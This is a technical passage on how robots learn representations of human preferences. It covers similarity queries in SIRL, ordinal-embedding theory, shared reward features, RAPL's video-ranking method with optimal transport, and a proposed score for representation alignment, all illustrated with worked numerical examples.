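Take three trajectories with two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A is low and far from the laptop (0.1, 0.9). B is low and close to it (0.1, 0.1). C is high and far from it (0.9, 0.9). The squared distance between two trajectories is:

d = height weight × (difference in height)² + laptop weight × (difference in laptop distance)²

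| Pair | Equal weights | Height weight doubled | Laptop weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (both low) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| A and C (both far from the laptop) | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| B and C | 1.28 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

With equal weights, A is as close to B as to C, and the query has no right answer. Someone who weights height more picks A and B, while someone who weights the laptop more picks A and C. The answer shows which feature matters more to that person, which is part of what a preference query is meant to measure.

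This is probably why some participants struggled to trade off the two features, and Bobu and colleagues conclude that similarity queries might not be entirely preference-agnostic.

Exact ties are rare, but the answer to a query often depends on the weights. It is the same under every weighting only if one pair is the closest on every feature. If the features of random trajectories vary independently, each of the three pairs is equally likely to be the closest on any one feature. The same pair is then closest on every feature in a third of queries with two features, and in one in 27 with four. In all other queries, some choice of weights would change the answer, though those weights might have to be extreme.

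Similarity answers can show how much a feature matters to a person, but not which direction the person prefers. Someone who wants the arm close to the laptop and someone who wants it far away can give identical answers, because both care about the distance and the formula uses only the size of a difference. Preference queries are still needed to find out what the person wants.

It is also harmless for similarity judgements to depend somewhat on how much a person cares about each feature. If Ana weights the laptop feature twice as heavily as height, the embedding stretches along the laptop feature, and the reward network can compensate later. SIRL can therefore use answers that reflect her preferences, as long as they give some weight to every feature that might matter later.

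Suppose Ana is thinking about an empty mug, and her weight on laptop distance is a hundredth of her weight on height. The largest possible difference in laptop distance then counts as much as a height difference of 0.1. Laptop distance can determine her answer to a query only when the trajectories are at almost the same height, so her answers to 100 random queries would contain little information about its weight. Pooling answers from several people helps if others are thinking about full mugs, but not if everyone is thinking about an empty one.

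The user study couldn't show whether this happens, because participants answered the similarity queries before the researchers assigned them a preference. Giving half the participants a scenario before the queries and comparing the two groups' answers would test this directly.

### What a complete set of answers determines

Suppose a robot has the answers to every comparison of distances among a set of points, but not the points' positions. It can rotate, reflect, shift or enlarge the whole arrangement without changing which of two distances is shorter. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015) writes these changes as:

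new position = λ × R(old position) + b

Here λ is the change of scale, R is a rotation or reflection, and b is the shift. Comparisons can never determine any of these. *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and Luxburg, 2014) proved a conjecture dating from the 1960s that the order of all the distances approximately fixes a large set of points up to these changes. That result uses comparisons of the distances between any two pairs of points. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* also covers triplets, where both distances start from the same point. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) takes this as the known result for ordinary space and studies the same question for points on a sphere.

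SIRL's queries provide slightly less information than these results assume. Three trajectories allow three comparisons, because each can be closer to either of the other two. When Ana picks P and Q, the robot learns that P is closer to Q than to R, and that Q is closer to P than to R. It doesn't learn whether R is closer to P or to Q. So even if she answered every possible query, a third of the comparisons would have no direct answer, though the robot could infer some of these from her other answers.

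Because the embedding can be freely rotated or reflected, its dimensions need not be features that anyone could name. One such change produced the dimensions u and v, each a mixture of height and closeness to the laptop. Infinitely many other pairs are possible, and SIRL's loss does not favour height and closeness themselves over any of them.

Differences between people could help find meaningful axes, and psychologists have long used them for this. If Ana stretches the arrangement along the laptop feature and Ben along height, usually only one pair of axes explains both sets of answers by stretching alone. SIRL discards this information because it pools everyone's answers into one embedding without estimating each person's weights.

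The theory also requires the points to cover the space without large gaps, and this matters for robots. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) gives an example with half the points between −0.1 and 0.1 on a line and the other half between 0.9 and 1.1. Halving the width of one group changes none of the answers, so the answers can't distinguish between quite different arrangements. The paper compares this to asking people about words when half are colours and half are animals. A robot that mixed coffee-carrying and table-wiping movements could have the same problem. Ana would always pair two movements from the same task, so the robot couldn't learn whether a given difference in carrying is larger than one in wiping.

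People's answers also have to be reliable or follow a known pattern of error. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (2016) assumes that people choose the closer point more than half the time. The robot can recover the distances exactly only if it has a formula for how the probability of each answer depends on them. The triplet loss contains no such formula, so it treats a guess between two almost equally close points like a confident answer.

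### How many answers it takes

A complete set of answers is out of reach for all but the smallest sets. With 100 trajectories, there are 485,100 possible comparisons of the form "is P closer to Q or to R?" Many are redundant, because the positions have far fewer degrees of freedom. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* (2011), proved that the number required grows at least in proportion to:

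d × n × log n

where n is the number of objects and d the number of dimensions. For 100 trajectories in six dimensions, this is about 4,000 with logarithms to base 2, although the proof doesn't determine the constant in front.

Their argument adds one object at a time. Suppose three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3. Their midpoints, at 0.5, 1.5 and 2, divide the line into four regions. The region a new point falls in determines which of the three is nearest, second nearest and furthest. So only four of the six conceivable rankings are possible, and telling them apart takes at least two yes-or-no answers. In more dimensions, lines or flat surfaces halfway between each pair of points replace the midpoints. Counting the regions gives the number of possible rankings, and its logarithm gives the number of answers needed. Summing that number over all n objects gives the formula.

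This minimum applies when a computer chooses each question based on the earlier answers. Jamieson and Nowak proposed asking a question only if the previous answers don't already determine its answer, and they conjectured that this comes within a constant factor of the minimum. *Revealing the Basis* (2018) later gave an algorithm that provably matches the minimum, but only for certain ideal datasets.

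Choosing questions at random works much worse, because a person would have to answer nearly every possible question to guarantee a complete embedding. Suppose the robot has already placed 100 trajectories in six dimensions and adds another. Ranking the 100 by their distance from the new one involves 4,950 possible pairwise comparisons. If Ana answers a random half of these, the chance that her answers determine the full ranking is below 2 per cent.

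SIRL uses random triplets. On the simulated arm, Bobu and colleagues drew them from trajectories between 10,000 pairs of start and goal positions. For 10,000 trajectories and four features, the formula gives about 530,000 comparisons. Since 1,000 answers provide only 2,000, the embedding should have failed by this standard.

SIRL didn't fail, because it solves a different problem. Jamieson and Nowak treat every object as a separate unknown, so learning where P belongs doesn't help place a nearly identical P′ until someone compares P′ with something. SIRL learns one function from trajectories to positions, and similar trajectories usually get similar positions. Its embedding can also get many close comparisons wrong and still be useful for learning rewards. The theorems therefore don't show whether SIRL's answers suffice. How many it needs depends on how well the network generalises, which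 only experiments can show.

Choosing questions more carefully would probably help but could make them harder to answer. Once the robot knows the rough arrangement, many of the remaining questions will be near-ties. Jamieson and Nowak's theory assumes that exact ties never occur, but with A, B and C, a person has to decide which feature matters more. Jamieson and Nowak also cite research in which people found long series of such questions tedious, and tedium could lead to more mistakes.

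### Information from exploration and grouping

Other researchers have learned representations from what people try, how they group behaviours and what they prefer. Their results help show which of SIRL's assumptions are necessary.

The exploratory actions that Dennler and colleagues collected depend on what people want at the time, yet the resulting embeddings helped to predict other people's choices. So answers can depend on preferences and still produce a representation that other people can use.

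Dennler and colleagues also tested whether a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions could capture a person's preferences for videos, sounds and head movements, using five embedding sizes for each. A method that used exploratory actions scored highest in 13 of the 15 cases, 12 times with reconstruction training and once without it. Reconstruction training had made SIRL's embedding worse on the simulated arm, so its value seems to depend on the kind of data.

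Grouping makes weaker demands on the person than SIRL does. When Mattson and Brown asked for the type of each swarm behaviour, the person didn't have to weigh one difference against another. The simulated swarms had 24 robots, each with one or two sensors that could detect only whether another robot was in the line of sight. Mattson and Brown tested the embeddings on 200 labelled behaviours by checking how often two behaviours of the same type were closer together than two of different types:

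| Embedding | Correct with one sensor | Correct with two sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 69.1% | 61.4% |
| Five hand-made features | 84.7% | 67.5% |
| Self-supervised training | 86.5% | 72.1% |
| Self-supervised training, human labels and filtering | 88.1% | 74.3% |

Self-supervised training accounted for most of the improvement over an untrained network. Human labels and filtering together added only about two percentage points to accuracy. The filter removed robot controllers unlikely to produce interesting behaviour. Mattson and Brown didn't report this accuracy for labels without the filter, so the labels alone may have added even less.

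A search that used the full method found an average of 6.1 distinct behaviours for two-sensor swarms, compared with 5.1 for the hand-made features alone and 5.3 for the hand-made features with the filter. This supports the idea that a learned measure of similarity can replace hand-made features. It gives weaker support for asking people to judge similarity, because rotating and cropping images already worked well. No one used the embedding to learn preferences.

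### Shared features from many people's preferences

SIRL's strongest competitor may be the multi-task approach that did poorly in its simulations. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, apply a version of it to the responses of language models. Their model learns a set of features that everyone shares and a separate list of weights for each person:

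reward for person h = sum over features of (weight for h × feature value)

The features come from preference queries alone, so nobody has to judge similarity. For a new person, the model keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights.

To test this, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each simulated person either liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 different people. The model received their choices but not the properties. Given ten answers from each of 500 people who had not contributed to training, it correctly predicted an average of about 70 per cent of their other choices. When the researchers learned the features without distinguishing between people and then fitted personal weights, the model did no better than a single reward for everyone.

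Two similar methods appeared at about the same time. *LoRe* (2025) also learns shared reward features from many users, then learns only the weights for each new user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports gains of 10 to 15 per cent over a single shared reward on a standard measure of prediction, with fewer than ten answers from each new user.

These results undercut the claim that a shared representation requires questions that don't depend on preferences. They also seem to conflict with SIRL's simulations, where spreading 1,000 preference queries over 50 people worked worse than spreading them over 10. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new people. Part of this bound remains however many answers each person gives, but that part shrinks towards zero as more people are added. For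 a fixed number of answers, the bound is smallest when every answer comes from a different person.

The two findings are compatible because the bound does not cover how well the model fits its training data. With 20 answers per person, a network may not be able to learn both each person's weights and the shared features. Barreto and colleagues had 60,829 training examples and started from a language model that could already represent text. SIRL's competitors had at most 1,000 queries and an untrained network. Preference queries may therefore be enough when data are plentiful, but similarity queries may still be better for a new robot with little data. No one has tested both on the same robot with tens of thousands of answers.

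The evidence for shared reward features also comes mainly from simulated people. To approximate real people more closely, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as stand-ins for individuals. The shared-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but each stand-in was trained on the preferences of many people and so represented a group average.

Preferences determine the shared features even less precisely than similarity answers do. If the robot doubles a feature and halves everyone's weight for it, all the rewards stay the same. The robot can also stretch and mix the features in any reversible way and adjust the weights to compensate, whereas similarity answers leave only rotation, reflection, shift and scale undetermined. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of people's choices, but the features are no easier to name.

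The greater danger is a feature that never affects anyone's choices. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines this condition in general and, as its subtitle indicates, treats diversity among users as necessary and sufficient for personalisation. For Ana's robot, the mug's tilt is such a feature if nobody minds it. Similarity answers could still teach the network to represent tilt if people notice it when they compare movements.

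## Learning what matters from camera images

In the tests of FERL and SIRL, the robot received the exact positions of its joints and the laptop. A robot in Ana's kitchen has cameras instead. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier methods for learning a person's representation used hand-defined features or short descriptions of the state, such as positions. It proposes Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), which learns from a person's rankings of videos. The paper tests RAPL in simulation, and *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a real robot.

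### Why images are harder

FERL's feature network took 27 or 36 numbers as input for each state, and SIRL's network took 97 on the simulated arm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for vision networks, contains 150,528 numbers. None of them is the laptop's position, so a network has to find the laptop before it can learn how distance from it matters. With an image for each state, a SIRL trajectory of 21 states would contain more than three million numbers, and 100 similarity answers were already too few when a trajectory contained 2,037.

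Images also contain many more spurious correlations. When Ana moves the robot's hand away from her laptop in a feature trace, the arm covers less of the screen and its shadow slides across the table. Both changes are steady along the trace, so a network could learn either of them instead of distance from the laptop. Varied traces help with the arm's position, but Ana can't easily vary the lighting or the wallpaper.

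Researchers usually start with a pretrained vision encoder, a network that has learned from a large image collection to turn a picture into a short list of numbers. They then fine-tune it, or train it a little further, for the robot's task, often using a substitute goal such as predicting what the camera will see next. Tian and colleagues object that such goals leave out the person, so the encoder can keep information about the wallpaper and lose the detail Ana cares about.

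### A definition of visual alignment

Tian and colleagues define alignment by comparing triplets of videos. For a representation φ and a distance d between videos, they collect every triplet in which the first video is closer to the second than to the third:

triplets of φ = all (i, j, k) for which d(φ(i), φ(j)) < d(φ(i), φ(k))

The robot's representation is aligned with Ana's to the extent that both give the same triplets. The two don't need the same dimensions or units, so the definition applies even though nobody can inspect hers directly. But there are infinitely many possible triplets, so the robot can only ask about a sample.

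With SIRL, Ana would say which videos are alike. With RAPL, she ranks three videos from best to worst, and RAPL infers that the best is more similar to the second than to the third. Training raises the probability of these inferences under the Bradley-Terry formula, with the negative distance in place of the reward.

In most of the simulations, the encoder was ResNet-18, a standard vision network pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Tian and colleagues replaced its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers per image and trained only that layer. This leaves about 16,000 adjustable numbers, compared with three million in SIRL's network for the arm. The difference partly explains how RAPL can learn from so few answers. But the new layer can only select and combine what the earlier layers already detect. If they don't respond to a slight tilt of a mug, Ana's rankings can't teach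 the robot to notice it.

### Matching videos with optimal transport

RAPL still needs a distance between two videos, which may run at different speeds. Each frame gets an equal share of its video's weight, and optimal transport finds the best way to move the weight of one video's frames onto the other's. Each move is scored as the share moved times the distance between the two frames' embeddings, and the best set of moves has the smallest total.

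Suppose the embedding has one dimension, which happens to measure clearance from the laptop in units of 10 centimetres. Ana's preferred video has three frames, with clearances of 5, 3 and 4. The robot tries two motions:

| | Clearances in order | Cheapest match to the preferred video | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion X | 3, 4, 6 | 3 to 3, 4 to 4, 6 to 5 | (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33 |
| Motion Y | 5, 0, 4 | 5 to 5, 0 to 3, 4 to 4 | (0 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 1 |

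Motion Y passes directly over the laptop and has a higher cost than X. Comparing the frames in order, first with first, second with second and so on, would have favoured Y, with an average difference of 1 against 1.67 for X, only because X's timing is different.

The same calculation supplies the reward. Each frame of the robot's video scores minus its own share of the cost, so Y loses its whole point at the frame over the laptop. This feedback arrives throughout the motion and shows the robot where it went wrong. RAPL therefore spends all of Ana's rankings on the encoder and doesn't train a separate reward network. It does need at least one video of the behaviour she wants. With several, it uses whichever is the cheapest match, so a robot can go round either side of the laptop if the preferred videos include both. (In practice, the embeddings have 32 dimensions and a faster approximate method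 finds the match. The 2024 paper prints the distance with a minus sign, which would make the worst matches count as the closest.)

This kind of reward favours motions that resemble the preferred video rather than motions with more of what made it good. Motion X lost a third of a point for keeping 60 centimetres away instead of 50, though Ana might not mind the extra distance.

The match also ignores the order of the frames. Motion X would match equally well if played backwards, so the method can't learn that a robot should rinse a sponge before wiping the table unless single images reveal what has already happened. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, note that robots trained with optimal transport often fail to keep events in order and may abandon the goal in long tasks. They instead measure how far a robot has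 progressed through the stages of a demonstration in the right order, so skipping a stage lowers the score.

### Rankings from a simulated person

The first experiments used X-MAGICAL, a simple two-dimensional world in which a robot pushes objects to a goal. In one task, the simulated person wanted the robot and objects to stay out of a forbidden zone. In the other, the person wanted two objects pushed together rather than one at a time. A computer used the true reward to rank 150 random triplets. The robot then learned to act by reinforcement learning, with rewards computed from images and ten expert videos.

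RAPL succeeded about 80 per cent of the time at avoiding the zone and 60 per cent at grouping, about as often as a robot trained on the true reward. On the avoiding task, RAPL reached 70 per cent success after 10 rounds of training, while the robot trained on the true reward took 100, possibly because the expert videos gave RAPL extra guidance.

Tian and colleagues then moved the grouping task to a simulated Franka arm and compared RAPL with these baselines:

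| Baseline | Source of its representation |
|---|---|
| Direct reward prediction (RLHF) | The same 150 rankings, used to predict a reward from each image |
| TCC | 500 demonstrations; frames from the same stage of the task should match |
| MVP | First-person videos; the network fills in hidden parts of images |
| Fine-tuned MVP | MVP with further training on images of the task |
| R3M | First-person videos, using the order of events and written descriptions |
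| ImageNet | Photographs, without any fine-tuning |

All the baselines except direct reward prediction used the same optimal-transport reward as RAPL. RAPL succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, again close to the rate achieved with the true reward, while no baseline got much above 10 per cent. The comparison with ImageNet is the most informative because RAPL starts from that encoder, so the large gap must come from the rankings.

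TCC failed because its embedding measures progress towards the goal, so it rewarded the robot for pushing one object to the goal by itself. When Tian and colleagues removed the preference for grouping objects from the X-MAGICAL task, so that only progress counted, TCC and RAPL reached similar success rates.

The evidence against direct reward prediction is less clear. The method judged X-MAGICAL videos nearly as well as RAPL did, and its results on the arm improved when the researchers doubled its rankings to 300, though RAPL still did much better with 150. RAPL's reward also used the ten expert videos, which direct prediction did not use. No baseline applied optimal transport to the encoder from direct prediction, so the experiments don't separate the benefit of RAPL's training from the benefit of those videos.

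With fewer rankings, RAPL's success on the arm fell gradually:

| Rankings | 150 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate success | 70% | 65% | 58% | 45% |

A harder version added cubes and rectangular blocks in several colours. The simulated person cared about shape and grouping but not colour. RAPL succeeded about 65 per cent of the time, while the baselines again succeeded about 10 per cent of the time or less. Over 100 videos, the rank correlation between RAPL's reward and the true one averaged 0.61, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. Direct prediction scored 0.26 and the unadapted ImageNet encoder −0.02. Although RAPL's correlation was far from perfect, the robot performed about as well as with the true reward. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, rewards that predicted nearly every choice led to bad behaviour. A reward for resembling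 an expert video may be safer to maximise because it gives the robot no reason to go far beyond what the expert did.

These simulations used images only for the reward. Every robot chose its actions using the true state, which made the comparison of rewards fairer but left out part of the difficulty of acting from camera images.

### A different robot body

An encoder that responds to the objects and not the arm should still work when the arm changes. Tian and colleagues trained encoders on videos of the Franka arm and used them to compute rewards for a Kuka arm, which looks different. RAPL again came close to the true reward, while the baselines rarely succeeded. Maps of the image regions that contributed most to the embedding fit this result, showing that RAPL's encoder responded mainly to the objects and the goal, while the encoder from direct prediction responded to the arm and the background.

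In X-MAGICAL, with an encoder trained on videos of a short stick, a longer stick succeeded at the grouping task about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the short stick. (The 2023 paper reports this same result as a 33 per cent improvement and the 2024 paper as 20 per cent.) The gain came from the longer stick's body, which can hold two objects together more easily, and not from a better reward. The result shows that the reward didn't restrict the longer stick to what the short one could do.

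### Twenty rankings on a real robot

The 2024 experiments used a real Franka arm, human rankings, and camera images throughout. The arm ran a diffusion policy, which generates a motion by refining random noise in steps. For each of three tasks, Tian and colleagues trained the policy on 100 demonstrations that included several ways of doing the task. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle without touching the inside, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and pick up a fork by the handle and lower it gently into a bowl.

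The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded the robot's own attempts and had the user rank 20 triplets of videos.
2. They trained RAPL on these rankings.
3. They used RAPL's reward to generate 200 further rankings without the user.
4. They adjusted the policy with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred motions more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the original policy.

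The last step avoids reinforcement learning, which would have required a simulator or many trials on the real arm. It also means that RAPL mostly shifted the robot towards behaviour it already knew. RAPL could have done little to make a robot lift a cup by the handle if the robot had never seen anyone do so.

The user then graded the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 new arrangements of each task. The table gives the share graded good:

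| Source of the rankings for adjusting the policy | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings, used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward prediction, from 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward prediction, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| TCC | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
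| MVP | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

RAPL with 20 human rankings and the baseline with 100 both average 0.67 across the tasks, which supports the claim that RAPL needs a fifth of the human input. This saving matters in practice because the researchers report that collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day. Each task had only 15 trials, however, so a difference of 0.1 is just one or two trials. That is too small to conclude that RAPL was better on the cup or worse on the fork than the baseline with 100 rankings, but RAPL scored much higher than direct prediction from the same 20 rankings on all three tasks.

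Nearly everyone would want a clean cup and unbroken chips, and the researchers specified these preferences in advance. The experiment therefore shows that RAPL can learn a preference from images with little feedback. It is still untested whether 20 rankings would capture a more personal preference, such as how close to a laptop is too close.

### From preference to similarity

RAPL assumes that if Ana ranks three videos, her first choice is more similar to her second than to her third. In SIRL, Bobu and colleagues tried to keep similarity separate from preference. This makes a large difference when, for example, Ana's weights are −10 for height and −20 for the laptop, while Ben's are −20 for height and −10 for the laptop.

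| | Height total | Laptop total | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Video 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −8 | −16 |
| Video 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −10 | −8 |

If both people weight the features equally when comparing the videos, they tell SIRL that videos 1 and 3 are the most alike, because their squared distance is 0.16 and the next smallest is 0.36. RAPL learns from Ana's ranking that video 1 is more like video 2 than video 3, and learns the opposite from Ben's. SIRL can therefore pool the two people's answers, but RAPL gets contradictory information from their rankings.

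RAPL's inference is always correct about reward. If video 1 has a higher reward than video 2, and video 2 has a higher reward than video 3, the reward gap between videos 1 and 2 must be smaller than the gap between videos 1 and 3. But an embedding that encoded only Ana's reward would therefore satisfy every triplet she provides. The pretrained layers and the 32 outputs probably preserve more than this single number, though the training doesn't guarantee it.

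With RAPL, whether she has to rank videos again depends on how her preferences change. Suppose she switches to an empty mug and now wants the arm close to the laptop to save space. If RAPL's embedding still represents closeness, a new preferred video may be enough, because the reward only compares the robot's motion with that video. If she instead starts to care about tilt, which never affected her rankings, the embedding may no longer contain that information, and she would then have to rank videos again. SIRL's embedding could still contain it. After training their encoders, Tian and colleagues changed the robot's body but not the person's preferences, so they didn't test either case.

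RAPL benefits from ignoring details that a person notices but doesn't care about, such as whether the arm curves left or right. It also used only 20 rankings per task on the real arm, whereas each reward in SIRL's user study used 70 preference answers on top of the shared similarity answers. If those numbers held on the same robot, starting again with RAPL after every change would take less human feedback than adding a new reward to SIRL's embedding. However, the numbers come from very different set-ups, and RAPL had the help of a pretrained encoder, so only a direct comparison could show whether this is true.

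### Reducing feedback further

Since 2025, several groups have tried to get more from a few labels, or to do without the user's labels altogether. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) leave a pretrained video network unchanged and use optimal transport to match whole unlabelled clips to clips that a person has already compared. If one unlabelled clip resembles the preferred clips and another the rejected ones, the method labels the first as preferred. With a reward learned from five human labels and 2,000 unlabelled pairs, a real robot arm lifted a banana in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 5 of 10 using the labels alone. On a drawer-opening task with ten labels, adding unlabelled pairs raised the number of successes from 5 to 7. In simulation, success averaged 74 to 82 per cent when the researchers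 changed the lighting, textures or background of the unlabelled videos, compared with 78 per cent without changes.

These results suggest that a good video network already removes much of the irrelevant detail. But its measure of similarity between clips is the same for every user, and the tasks tested whether the robot could do the job, not whether it did the job the way someone wanted. If Ana's preference depends on something the network barely represents, the method will spread her labels to the wrong clips. RAPL adjusts the encoder to her but needs a few more answers from her.

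Other methods get preference labels without asking the user. The ordered-progress measure of Luu and colleagues generates them from a small set of expert demonstrations. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to judge and reports 88.9 per cent average success, although such models often give no answer when two videos are hard to tell apart. Both methods save the user's time, but they can capture a personal preference only if it is visible in the demonstrations or stated in the model's instructions.

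*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents the most relevant recent method for preferences that change. People watch two videos, name ways the videos differ, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better video in each respect. One reward network learns to score a video for any named respect, and the policy takes the desired scores as input, so Ana could ask for more carefulness today and more speed tomorrow without retraining the robot. Like FERL, the method keeps features separate, and it learns them from camera images. Across four real and two simulated tasks, it improved on methods that use success labels or a single overall preference by 38 percentage points. It requires people to name what they care about, which RAPL doesn't.

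Some preferences are easier to demonstrate than to describe. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) adapts a robot to a person's way of folding clothes by contrasting 60 demonstrations of the preferred fold with 60 of a rejected one. Providing these demonstrations is far more work than ranking 20 triplets, but they can teach a fold the robot has never produced, whereas RAPL's user could only rank the robot's own attempts.

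Researchers are also using preferences to train vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts preference training from language models to them. In this field, "aligned" can also have a meaning unrelated to users' wishes. *HARP-VLA* (2026), for example, aligns a vision encoder so that videos of humans and robots match.

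These models can also lose preferences they have learned. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a new task without preference labels made a model better at the task but worse at following instructions about how to do it, such as where to grasp an object. Training the model to recognise preferences as well as act on them raised the share of preferences it followed on real robots from 52.5 to 92.5 per cent, with no new labels from people. The original training still needed demonstrations that people had labelled by preference.

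## Representation misalignment: definition, measurement and limits

Feature traces, similarity answers and video rankings are ways to bring a robot's representation closer to a person's. Comparing them requires a measure of closeness that works for both feature lists and embeddings. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues propose such a measure and use it to review more than 100 papers on robot learning.

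### A score for alignment

Ana and her robot observe the same scene differently. Her observations, o_H, are what she sees of the table from her chair, while the robot's observations, o_R, are joint angles and camera images. Each keeps only part of this information in a representation, φ_H(o_H) for Ana and φ_R(o_R) for the robot. Ana uses her representation to judge the robot's behaviour and choose what to teach it, but the robot learns a reward from its own.

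alignment = −(smallest possible sum over states of ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖²) − λ × (number of dimensions of φ_R)

F is a matrix that turns the robot's numbers into estimates of Ana's, multiplying each by a constant and adding the results. The first part of the score takes the best possible F and adds up the squared errors that remain. The second part charges the robot λ for every dimension it uses. Scores are zero or below, and higher is better. (The full definition sums over sequences of states, because a person or robot may need to remember earlier observations.)

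The definition comes from four requirements:

- The representation should contain everything relevant to the task, so that the robot can express the reward Ana wants. The squared errors measure this.
- It should contain nothing irrelevant, because irrelevant dimensions allow spurious correlations. The charge per dimension discourages them.
- The robot should be able to recover Ana's representation without much effort from her. Bobu and colleagues allow only a linear F because a more flexible conversion could take many more labelled examples to learn.
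- People should be able to understand the representation. The formula has no term for this. Bobu and colleagues argue that it comes almost for free, since a robot with a good F can show Ana scenes labelled with its estimates of her features.

A linear F also suits rewards that are weighted sums. If F recovers Ana's features exactly, multiplying F by her weights gives weights on the robot's dimensions that produce the same reward in every state. The embedding with dimensions u and v allows exact recovery, so it scores as well as height and closeness. If recovery is imperfect, the reward in a state is wrong by at most the length of her weight vector times the recovery error in that state. Ana's weight vector has length 22.4, so an error of 0.1 can change the reward by up to 2.24 points.

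### What the penalty decides

Suppose Ana represents two independent features, each with an average of zero and a variance of one, and the score covers N states.

| The robot represents | Squared error | Score | Score with N = 10,000, λ = 100 | Score with N = 10,000, λ = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0 | −2λ | −200 | −40,000 |
| One feature | N | −N − λ | −10,100 | −30,000 |
| Neither | 2N | −2N | −20,000 | −20,000 |

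Adding a dimension improves the score only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. An irrelevant third feature doesn't reduce the error, so it always lowers the score. Once λ exceeds N, the incomplete representation scores higher than the complete one, and an empty representation scores higher than both.

Bobu and colleagues leave λ to the designer, and the right value depends on the number of test states and the units of measurement, which have nothing to do with Ana. Because the formula sums the errors, testing the same robot on ten times as many states makes the penalty count a tenth as much relative to the total error. Measuring height in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the squared error in height by 10,000 but leaves the penalty unchanged.

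The formula also leaves out how much each feature matters. In the example, losing height adds as much error as losing closeness to the laptop, although Ana cares twice as much about the laptop. (The teaching risk of Haug and colleagues does include the weights.) Dangers that arise in few states add little to the error. Suppose a candle matters in 50 of 10,000 states, where its feature is 1 instead of 0. A robot that measures height perfectly but has no candle feature has a squared error of 50. A robot that has both features but is off by 10 centimetres on height everywhere has a larger error, about 100. A designer who cares about the candle has to include more states near it or give those states more weight.

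Applied literally, the formula can give a recovery error even when the robot has the information it needs, because F can scale and add the robot's numbers but can't supply a constant. For example, Ana's laptop feature is 0.3 minus the distance, so a robot that measures distance has the same information within 30 centimetres but lacks the constant 0.3. Giving the robot a dimension that always equals 1 solves this but adds a penalty of λ.

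### Other faults that look like misalignment

A robot with a perfect representation can still misbehave if its reward weights are wrong. Suppose it has all of Ana's features but gives the laptop a weight of −2 instead of −20. Path A, which goes over the laptop, then scores −4.6 and path B scores −6, so the robot takes path A. Its alignment score is still the maximum, because the formula doesn't include the reward weights. Ana needs to give more demonstrations or corrections to fix the weight, and teaching the laptop feature again would waste her time.

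*Robots That Know What to Ask* deals with a common cause of wrong weights. While Ana concentrates on keeping the mug upright, her distance from the laptop may vary from one demonstration to the next, and the robot can't tell whether she is indifferent or merely wasn't attending to it. The paper gives each feature its own β:

P(τ) is proportional to exp(sum over features of βᵢ × θᵢ × Φᵢ(τ))

If β for the laptop is zero, its weight drops out of the formula, and a weight of −20 fits Ana's demonstrations as well as 0. The robot therefore uses simulations to learn how much a feature's total normally varies between demonstrations when someone controls that feature and when they don't. It then looks for features whose totals vary a lot and asks Ana for more demonstrations that take them into account. Vernaza and Bagnell made the opposite assumption, and their method kept whatever varied most.

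Poor sensing is harder to separate from misalignment. If the camera places the laptop 15 centimetres to the left of its true position, the robot carries coffee over the laptop's right side despite having the correct feature and weight. Ana could teach it to compensate, but the correction would stop working as soon as someone moved the camera. The formula doesn't distinguish this fault from a badly learned feature, because the robot's representation is computed from its own observations, so any sensing error becomes a recovery error.

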